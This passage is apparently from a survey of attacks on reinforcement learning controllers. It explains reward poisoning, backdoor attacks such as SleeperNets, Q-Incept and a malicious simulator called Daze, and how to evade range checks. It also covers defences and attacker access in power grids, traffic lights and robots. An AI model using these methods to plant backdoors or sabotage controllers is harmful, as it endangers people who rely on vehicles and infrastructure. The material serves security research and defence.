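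The one-state example suggests why. Early in training, the victim tries both actions equally often, so an attacker who uses the whole 5 per cent on the first action can flip a tenth of its rewards. This lowers their average from 1 to 0.8, the same as the second action's. If the victim later takes the first action nine times in ten, the attacker can flip only 5.6 per cent of its rewards, and the average rises to 0.89. The first action then looks better, but only because the gap between the two actions is wide enough. If the second action had an average reward of 0.95, the attack would succeed, so the reassuring result may not carry over to tasks with closely matched options.

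### Controllers that are hard to poison

Agents that store values in a table are unusually easy to poison because the attacker can change the value of each action in each state separately. In a controller that generalises, changing one value can also change others. For example, suppose a vehicle can drive at 4, 6 or 8 metres per second and estimates reward as a linear function of speed. Whatever false rewards it receives, it will estimate at least as much reward for 4 or 8 as for 6, so an attacker cannot make it strictly prefer 6.

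*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for reward poisoning to succeed in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Earlier work mostly gave sufficient conditions. Because the new conditions are also necessary, they identify tasks that nobody can poison without large changes to the rewards, even if the learner has no special defence. When the researchers approximated deep reinforcement learning environments as linear ones, the theory distinguished vulnerable cases from robust ones. A developer could use such a check to compare reward designs before training, although its reliability in finding a design robust depends on the accuracy of the linear approximation.

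Learning from recordings has its own weakness because the controller can't try actions missing from them. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack on the range of actions the recordings cover. For example, if only a few trips in the delivery firm's archive show how to brake for a hidden cyclist, an attacker would have reason to corrupt those trips.

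### Defences

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with wide gaps between good and bad actions, because a wider gap raises the safe limit on Δ. This helps against an attacker whose changes have a fixed maximum size, such as a customer who can give at most five stars, but not against one who can write any number into the reward file.

Limiting rewards to a fixed range, as the original DQN did to stabilise training, also limits the effect of a false reward. But it can distort the task even without an attacker. In the example of the parked van, the reward is 1 for each stretch of street and 10 for delivery, and the penalty for a collision is 50. If the developer limits rewards to between −1 and 1, a safe trip returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and one that ends in a collision returns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 2.71 = 2.44. Pulling out, with a one-in-ten chance of hitting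 the cyclist, is worth 0.9 × 2.71 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.45, so the vehicle now pulls out.

Robust statistics have a similar problem. A learner that uses the median reward for each action would ignore the 15 false records in the batch of 100, but also real collisions that happen one time in ten.

A second source of information avoids this trade-off. Everitt and colleagues show that the controller can learn the true reward if it can find out what a state is worth while in other states, which they call *decoupled* feedback. If at most q of the states that provide this information are corrupt, the controller needs either one state known to be safe or more than 2q states, so that the majority is right. For the delivery firm, a parcel scanner at the customer's door could confirm progress independently of the satellite receiver. The guarantee fails if one attacker can corrupt both the scanner and the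 receiver.

Other defences change how the controller explores or reacts. Behzadan and Munir compared ordinary DQNs with NoisyNet versions, which explore by adding adaptive noise to the network's weights instead of occasionally acting at random. In three Atari games, the NoisyNet controllers were significantly more resistant to the policy induction attack. Behzadan and Munir attribute this partly to false observations transferring less well from the attacker's surrogate. They also describe a method by Havens and colleagues that compares each action's outcome with the expected outcome and switches to another sub-policy when they differ. This method made PPO controllers more robust to intermittent attacks on their observations during training.

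The COPA framework uses voting to certify policies learned from recorded data against poisoning. Suppose a firm developing a self-driving vehicle divides 20,000 recorded trips into 50 groups, trains a separate policy on each group and lets the policies vote on each action. When the vehicle is behind a van, 35 policies vote to wait and 15 to pull out. One poisoned trip can corrupt only the policy trained on its group, so nine poisoned trips can at worst change the vote to 26 against 24, and the vehicle still waits, but ten could produce a tie.

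The certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how large the false rewards are, but it covers only nine trips, or 0.045 per cent of the archive. Each policy also learns from just 400 trips, which may make all of them worse drivers. The vote guarantees only that poisoning didn't change this decision, so waiting may still have been wrong. To certify the return of a whole trip, the developer must also follow every decision the attacker could have changed and find the worst outcome. The number of possible routes can grow quickly with the length of the trip.

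## Backdoors and compromised training tools

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, appears in the observation. For example, an attacker might interfere with the delivery vehicle's training so that it pulls out past a parked van whenever its camera shows a yellow sticker. Without the sticker, the vehicle waits for the street to clear, so testers find nothing wrong on ordinary test drives.

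Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, call the attacker's two aims attack success and attack stealth. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, a⁺ the action the attacker wants, π⁺ the poisoned policy, and π a policy trained in the same way without interference. Attack success is the average probability of the wanted action when the trigger is present:

max over π⁺ of E[π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))]

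Stealth means that the poisoned policy earns nearly the normal return when the trigger is absent:

min over π⁺ of E[ |V(s; π⁺) − V(s; π)| ]

V is the expected return in the original task, and both averages run over the states s.

The success formula measures how often a triggered controller takes the attacker's chosen action, but not how much harm the attack does. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, tested two backdoors in Space Invaders. One controller took the chosen action in 23 per cent of triggered steps and lost 78 per cent of its score, while the other took it every time and lost 73 per cent. The stealth formula is also incomplete, because the training records of a controller with a normal return may still contain evidence of the attack, such as impossible rewards.

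### Backdoors and targeted poisoning

Targeted poisoning teaches an agent to behave badly in situations that arise without the attacker's help. A car that has learned to leave roundabouts by the wrong exit will do so at any roundabout, so a developer can discover the problem by testing the car at one. A backdoor activates only when someone presents the trigger after deployment. The attacker can therefore choose when and where the agent misbehaves, and the developer would have to guess the trigger to find the problem.

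A threat model for a backdoor has to cover the attacker's access during both training and deployment. The deployment access can be slight. For example, if the trigger for a self-driving vehicle is a yellow sticker on a van, anyone can put one there. The trigger must also be rare, because if yellow stickers are common in the town, the vehicle will misbehave at random and somebody will investigate. The word "targeted" doesn't distinguish other attacks from backdoors, because Rathbun and colleagues also use it for backdoors that aim at one fixed action.

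### Inside the training program

TrojDRL (Kiourti et al., 2019) modified 0.025 per cent of the training data. It adds a trigger to some observations, then sets the reward to +1 if the controller takes the action the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. Some versions also force the controller to take that action. The attacker has inner-loop access and must decide at each step whether to interfere, before seeing how the episode turns out.

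Fixed rewards fail when the action the attacker wants gives up too much future reward. Suppose that carrying on earns the vehicle 1 at every later step, while the attacker's action ends the trip with no further reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, carrying on is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. When the trigger is present, TrojDRL's rewards of ±1 lower this to 8 and raise the value of the attacker's action to 1, so the vehicle still carries on. The attacker would need rewards larger than ±4.5, or ±49.5 with γ at 0.99. Large fixed rewards can also make normal driving worse, because the vehicle may learn to take a longer route that passes more triggers.

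SleeperNets uses outer-loop access. The attacker waits until the episode is over, estimates how much return followed each step, and subtracts it from the rewards of the triggered steps:

r = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 if the controller took the wanted action and 0 otherwise. In the example, carrying on receives a reward of −9, which cancels the 9 that follows, so carrying on has a value of 0 and the wanted action has a value of 1. Adjusting the reward one step earlier stops the triggered steps from affecting the values of ordinary states. Across six simulated tasks, SleeperNets had an average success rate of 100 per cent and kept at least 96.5 per cent of the normal return. In the same tests, TrojDRL without forced actions succeeded between 57 and 99.8 per cent of the time.

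Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a simple range check would catch a reward of −9 in a task where rewards run from 0 to 1. In the game Q\*bert, which has that reward range, the backdoor attacks SleeperNets and TrojDRL inserted rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. When Rathbun et al. kept all rewards within the natural range and let the attacks poison 0.3 per cent of steps, SleeperNets succeeded 11 per cent of the time in Pacman and never in Frogger.

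Their own attack, Q-Incept, stays within the range by also changing the recorded actions. It selects steps where the controller's choice turned out well, adds the trigger to the observation, and replaces the recorded action with the one the attacker wants. In the example, the vehicle carried on and earned 9, but the altered record credits that 9 to the wanted action. A permitted reward of 1 brings the total to 10, so the wanted action now looks better than carrying on.

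Q-Incept's success rate was 100 per cent in five of seven tasks. It reached 93 per cent in a network-defence task and 62 per cent in motorway merging, where it had to poison 10 per cent of the steps. Without the changed actions, its success rate in the network-defence task stayed below 5 per cent.

A range check can't detect these records, but their recorded actions don't lead to the recorded next states. The replay check described earlier will reveal this mismatch if the simulator is deterministic. If the attacker has altered 0.3 per cent of the steps, a random sample of 1,000 steps has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered step.

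### Through datasets, components and weights

An attacker who can alter something the developer downloads doesn't have to break into the training computer. BAFFLE plants backdoors in datasets of recordings used for offline learning. The attacker has to alter the dataset before training starts, so they can't adapt the attack to the learner's progress. The voting defence from the previous section applies here, but it offers no guarantee if the attacker has poisoned recordings in most of the groups.

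Vyas and colleagues attack two other downloads. TrojanentRL is a malicious *rollout buffer*, the component that stores recent steps until the next policy update. A developer who retrains the controller from scratch with the same buffer plants the backdoor again. Vyas and colleagues therefore call the attack robust against every defence that relies on retraining, but this is true only if the developer keeps using the malicious buffer. They also say the attack needs far less access than earlier ones. The attacker never has to enter the developer's computer, but the buffer still changes observations, actions and rewards, as Q-Incept does.

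InfrectroRL edits the weights of a trained network and needs no training data. It uses one neuron in each layer to form a path that stays inactive until the trigger appears, then pushes the network towards the action the attacker wants. On images without the trigger, the network behaves as it would without those neurons, so how much performance it loses depends on how useful they were. In six Atari games, the edited networks kept between 85 and 100 per cent of their normal performance.

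The table includes Daze, an attack through the simulator.

| Attack | Channels read | Channels written | Timing | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL (2019) | Observations and actions, step by step | Observations and rewards, sometimes actions | Training, inner loop | 57–99.8% in six tasks, without changing actions |
| SleeperNets (2024) | Whole episodes | Observations and rewards | Training, outer loop | 100% in six tasks, but 0–100% in seven when rewards stay in range |
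| Q-Incept (2024) | Whole episodes | Observations, actions and rewards | Training, outer loop | 62–100% in seven tasks |
| TrojanentRL (2025) | Steps that pass through the buffer | Observations, actions and rewards | Every training run that uses the buffer | 23–100% in six Atari games |
| InfrectroRL (2025) | Weights | Weights | After training | 99–100% in six Atari games |
| Daze (2026) | Actions and simulated states | Observations and the effects of actions | Training, inner loop | 92–99% in five robot tasks, 98–100% in four Atari games |

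Success rates from different papers aren't comparable. TrojDRL's success rate in Breakout is 99.8 per cent in the SleeperNets paper but 26.9 per cent in the paper by Vyas and colleagues, which uses a different version of the attack and measures success differently. The papers also disagree about the access SleeperNets requires. Vyas and colleagues list knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, while the SleeperNets paper lists no such requirement.

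### A simulator that never touches the reward

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who publishes a malicious simulator. Many robot simulators take an action and return the next state, and the developer's own code computes the reward. The attacker therefore can't read or change rewards, whereas all the earlier training-time attacks in the table do.

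SleeperNets argues that outer-loop attacks need no more access than inner-loop ones, because both require access to the training computer. The later Daze paper, which shares three authors with SleeperNets, describes outer-loop access as more invasive and often dependent on malware that can reach the computer's memory. The SleeperNets argument holds for an attacker who is already on the computer, but a simulator's supplier has only inner-loop access, because the completed episodes are held in the developer's own program.

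Daze uses three steps to make the attacker's chosen action optimal. Suppose the vehicle is behind the parked van, where waiting is worth 9 and pulling out is worth 4.6. The attacker wants it to pull out when the sticker is in view.

1. Random actions are worse than reasonable ones. In any state, the best action is worth at least as much as the average action. Here the average is 6.8.
2. Ignoring the wanted action leads to random transitions. If the vehicle waits when the sticker is present, the simulator carries out randomly chosen actions for one or more steps. Waiting is now worth at most 6.8.
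3. Obeying has no bad consequences. If the vehicle chooses to pull out, the simulator doesn't carry out that action. It shows the same scene without the sticker and lets the vehicle choose again. The vehicle waits, which is worth 9.

During training, pulling out in front of the sticker therefore has a value of 9, and waiting has a value of at most 6.8. On a real street, nothing intercepts the action, so the value of pulling out returns to 4.6 and the vehicle may hit the cyclist. Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in the malicious simulator always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present and is optimal for the original task when the trigger is absent.

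### Testing the premises

The inequality in the first step holds for any task, but it allows the best action to be no better than the average one, in which case random actions would not be a punishment. The proof therefore assumes that random behaviour is never part of an optimal policy. This assumption fails for rock-paper-scissors against a perfect opponent, but holds for almost all driving and robotics tasks. The attack can tolerate a few states where the choice of action doesn't matter, because the random actions are likely to cause trouble soon afterwards.

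The third step holds exactly in the theory, but in the practical version obeying uses up a time step. If that step earns no reward, obeying is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is still more than 6.8. But if the vehicle is choosing between waiting, worth 9, and a side street, worth 8.8, one random choice is worth 8.9 on average. That is more than 8.1, so the vehicle does better by ignoring the trigger. The attacker would need a longer run of random actions, or a victim with γ closer to 1.

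The proof also assumes that triggered observations never occur normally. Rathbun and colleagues ensured this in their tests on three simulated MuJoCo robots by adding an artificial flag to the sensor readings. The tests show that the incentive works, but not that a realistic trigger would work.

With 1 per cent of steps triggered, Daze's success rate on the three robots ranged from 92.4 to 98.5 per cent, counting an action as a success if every part of it was within 0.2 of the target. Versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets adapted to continuous actions reached at most 65.5 per cent, although the Daze team made those adaptations and notes that better ones may be possible. Two of the robots maintained their normal performance, while the return on the third, HalfCheetah, fell from 1,736 to 1,628, which is about the usual variation between training runs.

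In four Atari games, with a small checkerboard as the trigger, the attack's success rate was between 97.6 and 99.9 per cent. It was lowest in Breakout, where the player can often stand still without consequence. This is consistent with the first premise, but the difference is small. Daze's normal score in Breakout was 466, lower than TrojDRL's 495 and SleeperNets' 490, which contradicts the paper's claim that Daze's normal scores greatly exceed those of earlier attacks.

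Two further tasks were also run on physical robots. A TurtleBot had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and a Fetch robot had to carry a ball to a table. The researchers measured the success rates of 92.3 and 93.2 per cent in simulation, although the paper lists them under the heading "Real World Environments". For the physical robots, they provide photographs, videos and the speeds recorded in two runs at the intersection. With the trigger in view, the TurtleBot accelerated and hardly turned. This is good evidence that the backdoor can work on physical robots, but the researchers report no success rate for them.

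### When the attacker controls only the camera

Robots often combine a camera with other sensors. An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor but can't control the distances that a laser scanner measures, which change with the robot's position. The same patch is therefore paired with different scanner readings each time, and a backdoor that depends on one exact combination of image and distances may fail.

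Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a TurtleBot3 robot in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*. Their method, DGBA, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce many variations of a patch. During training, the controller learns to respond to the full range of variations instead of one pattern. The attack adds patches only at the 5 per cent of steps that matter most to the policy update, and it varies their size and brightness to imitate real viewing conditions. The patch covers 3.6 per cent of the camera image.

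The researchers measured these rates on the physical robot, with PPO as the training method:

| Attack | Reaches the goal without the trigger | Takes the attacker's action with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL, a variant of TrojDRL that selects important states | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% |

DGBA's success rate fell to 43.4 per cent with a single fixed patch, so varying the patch makes the attack more effective. SleeperNets' success rate fell from 100 per cent in simulation to 21.3 per cent here, which shows that simulated success rates may not hold on robots.

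DGBA needs more access than its stated threat model suggests. In that model, the attacker can alter a small share of the training images but not the reward. The published algorithm also updates the policy directly towards the action the attacker wants, and it uses the policy to improve the patches. Somebody who only supplies images can't do either, so the attacker must control part of the training program, which is more than Daze requires. TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets influence the policy through rewards instead, so some of DGBA's lead over them may come from its extra access.

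The DGBA paper, which appeared in January 2026, describes moving backdoored policies from a simulator to a physical robot. A month later, Rathbun and colleagues presented Daze as, to their knowledge, the first reinforcement learning backdoor to transfer from a simulator to robot hardware. That claim looks doubtful given the publication dates, although they don't establish who ran the experiments first, and papers can change between versions. DGBA has better hardware evidence because it reports success rates, but Daze's attacker is more worrying because they never need access to the victim's training program.

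### What a defender needs

Defences vary in what they require of the defender, and a company that buys a finished controller may have neither its weights nor its training data. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, who are not the group behind the model-stealing study, compare the requirements of several methods:

| Defence | How it works | Needs weights? | Needs clean data? | Retrains the controller? |
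|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE (2024) | Reconstructs the trigger and trains the controller to ignore it | Yes | No | Yes |
| BIRD (2023) | Removes neurons that respond to the backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation monitoring (2024) | Looks for unusual patterns of neuron activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| State sanitisation (2022) | Removes parts of the observation that don't occur in clean data | No | Yes | No |
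| Plan2Cleanse (2026) | Searches for triggers in a simulator and replans when one appears | No | No | No |

Vyas and colleagues tested SHINE and BIRD in three Atari games, and both defences worked well against TrojDRL. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, controllers attacked with TrojDRL averaged 20.9 after SHINE and 20.0 after BIRD. Those attacked with InfrectroRL averaged −20.4 and −19.9, close to the worst possible score. The TrojDRL results suggest that the defences were working as intended, but Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce the performance reported in SHINE's paper, even though they used its official code and corresponded with its first author.

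Vyas and colleagues recommend monitoring neuron activity instead of looking for triggers in the image. This seems reasonable against InfrectroRL, whose planted path becomes active only when the trigger appears. But the defender needs the weights and clean observations for comparison, and BIRD's failure shows that defenses that work on the neurons can still fail.

Plan2Cleanse treats the search for a trigger as a planning problem. An imaginary opponent chooses a sequence of inputs that minimises the controller's return:

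max over a₁, …, a_T of E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (−rₜ) ]

The inputs that trigger a backdoor can be patches on an image or, in a competitive game, the moves of another robot. Some backdoors respond only to a particular sequence of moves, so checking single images cannot reveal them. The search for such a sequence builds a tree of possible sequences, explores further where the return falls most, and replays the best candidates to confirm that they reliably cause a failure.

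In a game between simulated humanoid robots, Plan2Cleanse found a working trigger in 99.7 per cent of searches, compared with 60.9 per cent for PolicyCleanse, an older method that trains a second controller to look for triggers. The difference was greater in a simulated mobile network whose backdoor rarely responded to its trigger, where the rates were 73.5 and 12.1 per cent. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in unpoisoned controllers, but a more thorough search might find apparent triggers in them, since Gleave and colleagues showed that an opponent's movements can make an ordinary humanoid fall over.

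Once it has found a trigger, Plan2Cleanse checks for similar inputs during operation. When one appears, it simulates alternative actions and uses the best one instead. This raised the poisoned humanoid's win rate from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent. On a four-legged robot, PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3 per cent against 31.3 for Plan2Cleanse. Choosing each replacement action takes 2,000 simulated steps in these games, so a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second would have 50 microseconds for each step. In the mobile network, 50 steps were enough, and the calculation took 26 milliseconds.

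By default, the search looks for triggers that lower the return. If the reward code counts only deliveries made, the search would miss a trigger that makes the delivery vehicle take the parcel to a thief by an equally efficient route. Chen and colleagues allow the defender to replace the return with another measure of harm, but the defender must anticipate that harm.

Daze is a problem for every defence that needs clean data, because a developer whose only simulator is malicious has no clean data. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the developer can inspect. They warn that an attacker could disguise Daze as *domain randomisation*, the common practice of varying a simulator's appearance and behaviour so that controllers work better in the real world.

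Plan2Cleanse doesn't need clean data, but its results depend on the simulator too. When Daze's simulator inserts the trigger and the vehicle responds with the dangerous action, the simulator discards it, so the return stays normal. A developer should therefore add the candidate triggers separately and run the search in a simulator from a different supplier.

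## Attacker access in vehicles, robots and infrastructure

Whether an attack that works in an experiment threatens a real machine depends on where learned controllers run and what prevents an attacker from reaching them. Public accounts describe few critical systems that depend on a learned controller.

### Where learned controllers run

Robotics is the clearest case of deployment. In 2024, Boston Dynamics began shipping a learned policy as part of the walking controller of Spot, its four-legged robot. In Japan, Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement learning program run part of a chemical plant for 35 days in 2022, and the plant later adopted it for routine use. That program uses kernel methods rather than a deep network, so results on deep networks don't automatically apply to it.

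Other physical uses have been trials. In 2022, DeepMind published tests of a learned controller for the cooling equipment in two commercial buildings and reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. The same year, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center published experiments in which a deep network controlled the magnetic coils that shape a fusion plasma. In 2023, a drone trained at the University of Zurich beat champion human pilots on a race track. Experts supervised all of these trials, which took place on sites that outsiders could not easily enter.

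Reinforcement learning's role in driving is harder to establish. Demontis and colleagues say in passing that Waymo and Tesla use it in their cars, but don't identify which decisions it is used for. This matters because an attacker would gain much less control over the car by compromising a policy that suggests when to change lane than one that steers.

In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) expect large-scale use of deep reinforcement learning in traffic signal control in the near future. They note that Alibaba had installed its City Brain traffic management system in more than 20 Chinese cities, but they don't claim that deep reinforcement learning sets the lights there.

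For electricity grids, almost all the published work uses simulation. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) plan for an assistant that advises a human dispatcher on how to relieve overloaded power lines, which they present as a way to avoid full automation.

### What surrounds the policy

In Tjhay and colleagues' design, the dispatcher reviews the network every five minutes. The assistant recommends an action and gives its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation, or use a conventional power-flow program to look for another action.

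One threat model for an AI assistant to equipment operators covers only attacks on the assistant's observations. It excludes other attacks because the reward function and trained model sit in secured computer systems, from which the operator can quickly restore them, and commands to the equipment travel through systems with high security standards. This is reasonable for an intruder who arrives after installation, but it leaves out suppliers, who could include a backdoored simulator or weight file in an ordinary delivery to the secured system.

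A *state estimator* usually sits between the meters and the policy. This program combines many measurements into one consistent estimate of the grid's state and rejects readings that don't fit. Suppose meters on two lines into a substation read 40 and 60 megawatts, and a third meter reads the total, 100. An attacker who changes the first reading to 44 creates a mismatch of 4 megawatts, which the estimator detects if the meters are accurate to within 1 megawatt. If the attacker also changes the total to 104, the readings agree again. To get false data past the estimator, an attacker must therefore write to more channels and know how the network is connected.

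Tjhay and colleagues let their simulated attackers change each value by up to 10 per cent, because Zheng and colleagues had written in an earlier study that state estimation misses changes up to that size. No single percentage can be right for every grid. In the example, a 10 per cent change to the first meter is easy to detect on its own but cannot be detected if the total changes too.

Whether the dispatcher can catch bad advice also depends on where the attacker gains access. In Tjhay and colleagues' tests, the attacker intercepts only the data sent to the assistant, so a dispatcher who checks the recommendation against the true measurements could see that it won't help. If the attacker changes the readings at the substation, the dispatcher's own calculation uses the same false data and may confirm the bad advice.

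Some safety layers give an attacker new options. An *interlock* is a device or program that overrides the controller when the system reaches a hard limit, for instance by shutting down a chemical reactor that gets too hot. It can stop a poisoned cooling policy from causing an explosion, provided it has its own thermometer. But anyone who can falsify that thermometer's readings can shut down the plant without touching the policy.

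| Layer | What it prevents | What it leaves open or adds |
|---|---|---|
| State estimator | A false reading that other meters contradict | Consistent changes to several readings |
| Several kinds of sensor | Deceiving the controller through one of them | Real changes to the scene, which every sensor reports correctly |
| Conventional controller that carries out the policy's targets | Abrupt or out-of-range movements | Harmful targets within the normal range |
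| Interlock | Actions that cross a hard limit | False alarms that stop the plant |
| Human operator | Advice that looks wrong on true data | Data that misleads the operator too, and decisions too fast to review |

Cars have some of these layers. Demontis and colleagues divide the driving system into perception, planning and control, with overlapping sensors such as laser scanners (range up to 200 metres) and cameras (about 100 metres). An engineer can check what passes between the stages, for example whether the planner's input includes a car that the radar doesn't detect. *End-to-end* systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into driving commands, largely remove those checkpoints. The human layer also disappears as automation increases. On the industry's scale of driving automation, the driver of a Level 3 car may have to take over at any time, whereas a Level 4 car has to operate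 without relying on a driver.

### Cheating the traffic lights

Qu and colleagues studied attackers who want to shorten their journeys rather than cause damage. In the study, traffic lights learn to choose signal phases from the number of vehicles waiting, which they count from messages the vehicles send. A driver with several digital certificates can pretend to be several vehicles.

The experiment used a simulation of Monaco with 30 signalised junctions and 493 vehicles, of which 30 colluded. Each colluding vehicle could report itself as anything from 0 to 10 vehicles. The attackers knew nothing about the lights' policies and learned by reinforcement what to report, while sharing information with partners near the same junction. The table gives average waiting times in seconds:

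| What the 30 vehicles report | Their own wait | Everyone else's wait |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| Always ten vehicles | 2.0 | 37.6 |
| Whatever the learned policy chooses | 1.2 | 40.9 |

The learned attack cut the colluders' waiting time by 92.5 per cent. The others waited about 62 per cent longer. Because there were 463 of them, they lost roughly 17 seconds in total for every second the colluders saved.

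The attack in the middle row, always claiming to be ten vehicles, matters more for a threat model because it needs no learning and still cut the colluders' wait by 87 per cent. Qu and colleagues suggest updating the lights' policy often, because an attacker might need a year or more of real driving to learn against it. That would slow down only attackers who use learning to gain the last 0.8 seconds. Their other suggestions, strict certificate control and anomaly detection, address both attacks. A camera or a sensor in the road could also expose the false claim, since ten queuing cars take up about 70 metres.

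An interlock that prevents conflicting green lights wouldn't detect the attack, because every signal phase is legal. The attack is also hard to classify. Demontis and colleagues list it as steering the system to a chosen state, but the colluders don't care what state the junction is in as long as they get through. A threat model that lists only sabotage would miss them, even though people with something to gain probably outnumber saboteurs.

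### False readings in the grid

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) compared learned controllers with a conventional one under attack. The controllers had to keep voltages and line flows within limits by adjusting generators and batteries. The attacker could query the controller and change its normalised measurements by up to 5 per cent, but could not inspect its internals or tamper with the grid itself.

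On a simulated grid with 39 buses (the points where lines and equipment connect), attacks reduced the average reward of a PPO controller from −2.91 to −15.44 and that of a second learned controller from −1.42 to −8.21. The reward of a *model predictive controller*, which plans with a simplified physical model of the grid, fell only from −1.41 to −2.44. On a smaller grid, false readings led a PPO controller to charge a battery at peak demand, which overloaded a line for more than 8 hours of a 24-hour test.

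The attack queried the controller for each measurement, which took up to half a second per decision. A similar method was hundreds of times too slow for Pong, but a grid controller that acts every few minutes leaves the attacker plenty of time. Slow processes like this also give the operator time to check each decision.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a controller that reroutes power by switching lines, reducing its reward by more than 75 per cent. This result is weaker evidence because, even without an attack, the controller kept the grid running for only 18 steps on average, while the best controllers for similar tasks last for hundreds.

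More recent voltage controllers are still vulnerable if developers train them in the ordinary way. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a double DQN to set the equipment on a simulated 123-bus network once an hour. Their attacker has the network's weights and can alter every voltage reading. They compared FGSM with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps in place of a single large one. Over 50 simulated days, the results were:

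| Attack on the ordinary controller | Average reward | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | 650 |
| FGSM | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 |

FGSM reduced the reward more, but PGD did more harm to the voltages, so an operator who ranked the attacks by reward would prepare for the wrong one. A controller trained under FGSM still had 257 violations when attacked with PGD, while one trained under PGD had none under either attack.

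This defence may be weaker than its results suggest. The ordinary controller had 650 violations with no attacker present, so some of the improvement could come from better training in general. The controller trained under PGD was also tested against the same attack with the same settings. The attacks that plan over a whole episode, which broke regularised robot controllers, would be a harder test.

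The attack budget is also large, since the attacker could shift each voltage reading by 10 per cent of nominal, while voltages should stay within 5 per cent of nominal. A healthy bus could therefore appear to deviate by twice the permitted amount. Anyone monitoring the same readings would see alarms, so the attack is plausible mainly where the attacker can alter only the controller's copy of the data.

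### Cutting lines

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, gave the attacker control of the grid itself. (This is not the group that tested a printed patch on a toy robot.) Their victims included two winners of a 2020 competition series called Learning to Run a Power Network, the KAIST and PARL agents. The attacker could disconnect one line every 50 steps, chosen from about a sixth of the lines, and the researchers excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. Each step stands for five minutes, and the table gives the average number of steps before a blackout:

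| Who chooses the line | KAIST agent, 14-bus grid | KAIST agent, 118-bus test grid | PARL agent, 118-bus test grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Chance | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Chance, favouring heavily loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| An attacker trained against the agent's policy | 160 | 35 | 7 |

An attacker that chooses lines at random causes between 72 and 97 per cent of the loss in survival time that the trained attacker causes. The agents therefore have a reliability problem even without an attacker, because storms also cause lines to fail and grid operators normally plan to survive the loss of any single component.

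Keeping the agents secret would not have protected them either. An attacker trained against the KAIST agent also cut the survival time of a third agent, Nanyang's, from 451 steps to 98. Pan and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned which lines are critical, which depends on the grid rather than on the agent under attack.

After training against the learned attacker, the KAIST agent survived 333 steps under that attack, up from 46, and the full 864 steps without an attack. Pan and colleagues kept the attacker fixed during this training and left alternating rounds of attack and defence for later work. The Go experiments suggest that a new attacker would do better against the retrained agent.

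Reinforcement learning agents that control power grids can still fail when they face an opponent. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, tests PPO agents against an opponent on a simulated 14-bus grid. In twelve combinations of settings, the agents completed none of their episodes and survived for less than 5 per cent of the steps.

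Somebody who can open circuit breakers can black out customers without fooling a neural network, so studies of this kind mainly test how well a learned controller copes with damage. Researchers also propose learned controllers as a defence against such damage. In *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to use batteries to compensate when an attacker forces several generators to cut their output. In simulation, it computed each response in 0.21 milliseconds, far faster than any human dispatcher could. But the policy responds only to attacks it can observe, so an attacker could also target the measurements that reveal the lost generation.

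### Cars and robots

Demontis and colleagues list 14 attacks on driving tasks, including the colluding vehicles. Ten of the 14 target end-to-end systems. Most of the researchers did not test their attacks on real cars, which Demontis and colleagues attribute to the price of autonomous vehicles. Only a few considered actions that someone could carry out in the physical world, such as painting patterns on the road.

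Besides the sensor noise and delays mentioned earlier, the studies largely leave out calibration errors, weather, lighting and road conditions. Any of these could stop a carefully calculated alteration from working. They could also help an attacker, since a small alteration may be enough to make a controller fail if it already struggles in low sun.

The access an attack requires seems a better guide to how realistic it is than the damage reported. Four of the 14 attacks rewrite the sensor input, which requires access to the car's electronics. Three more require access to training. Without either kind of access, an attacker can still paint a road, leave an object beside it, or drive badly in front of the victim, as the adversarial road users described earlier do. A developer with limited money should test these attacks first, even if sensor attacks do more damage in simulation.

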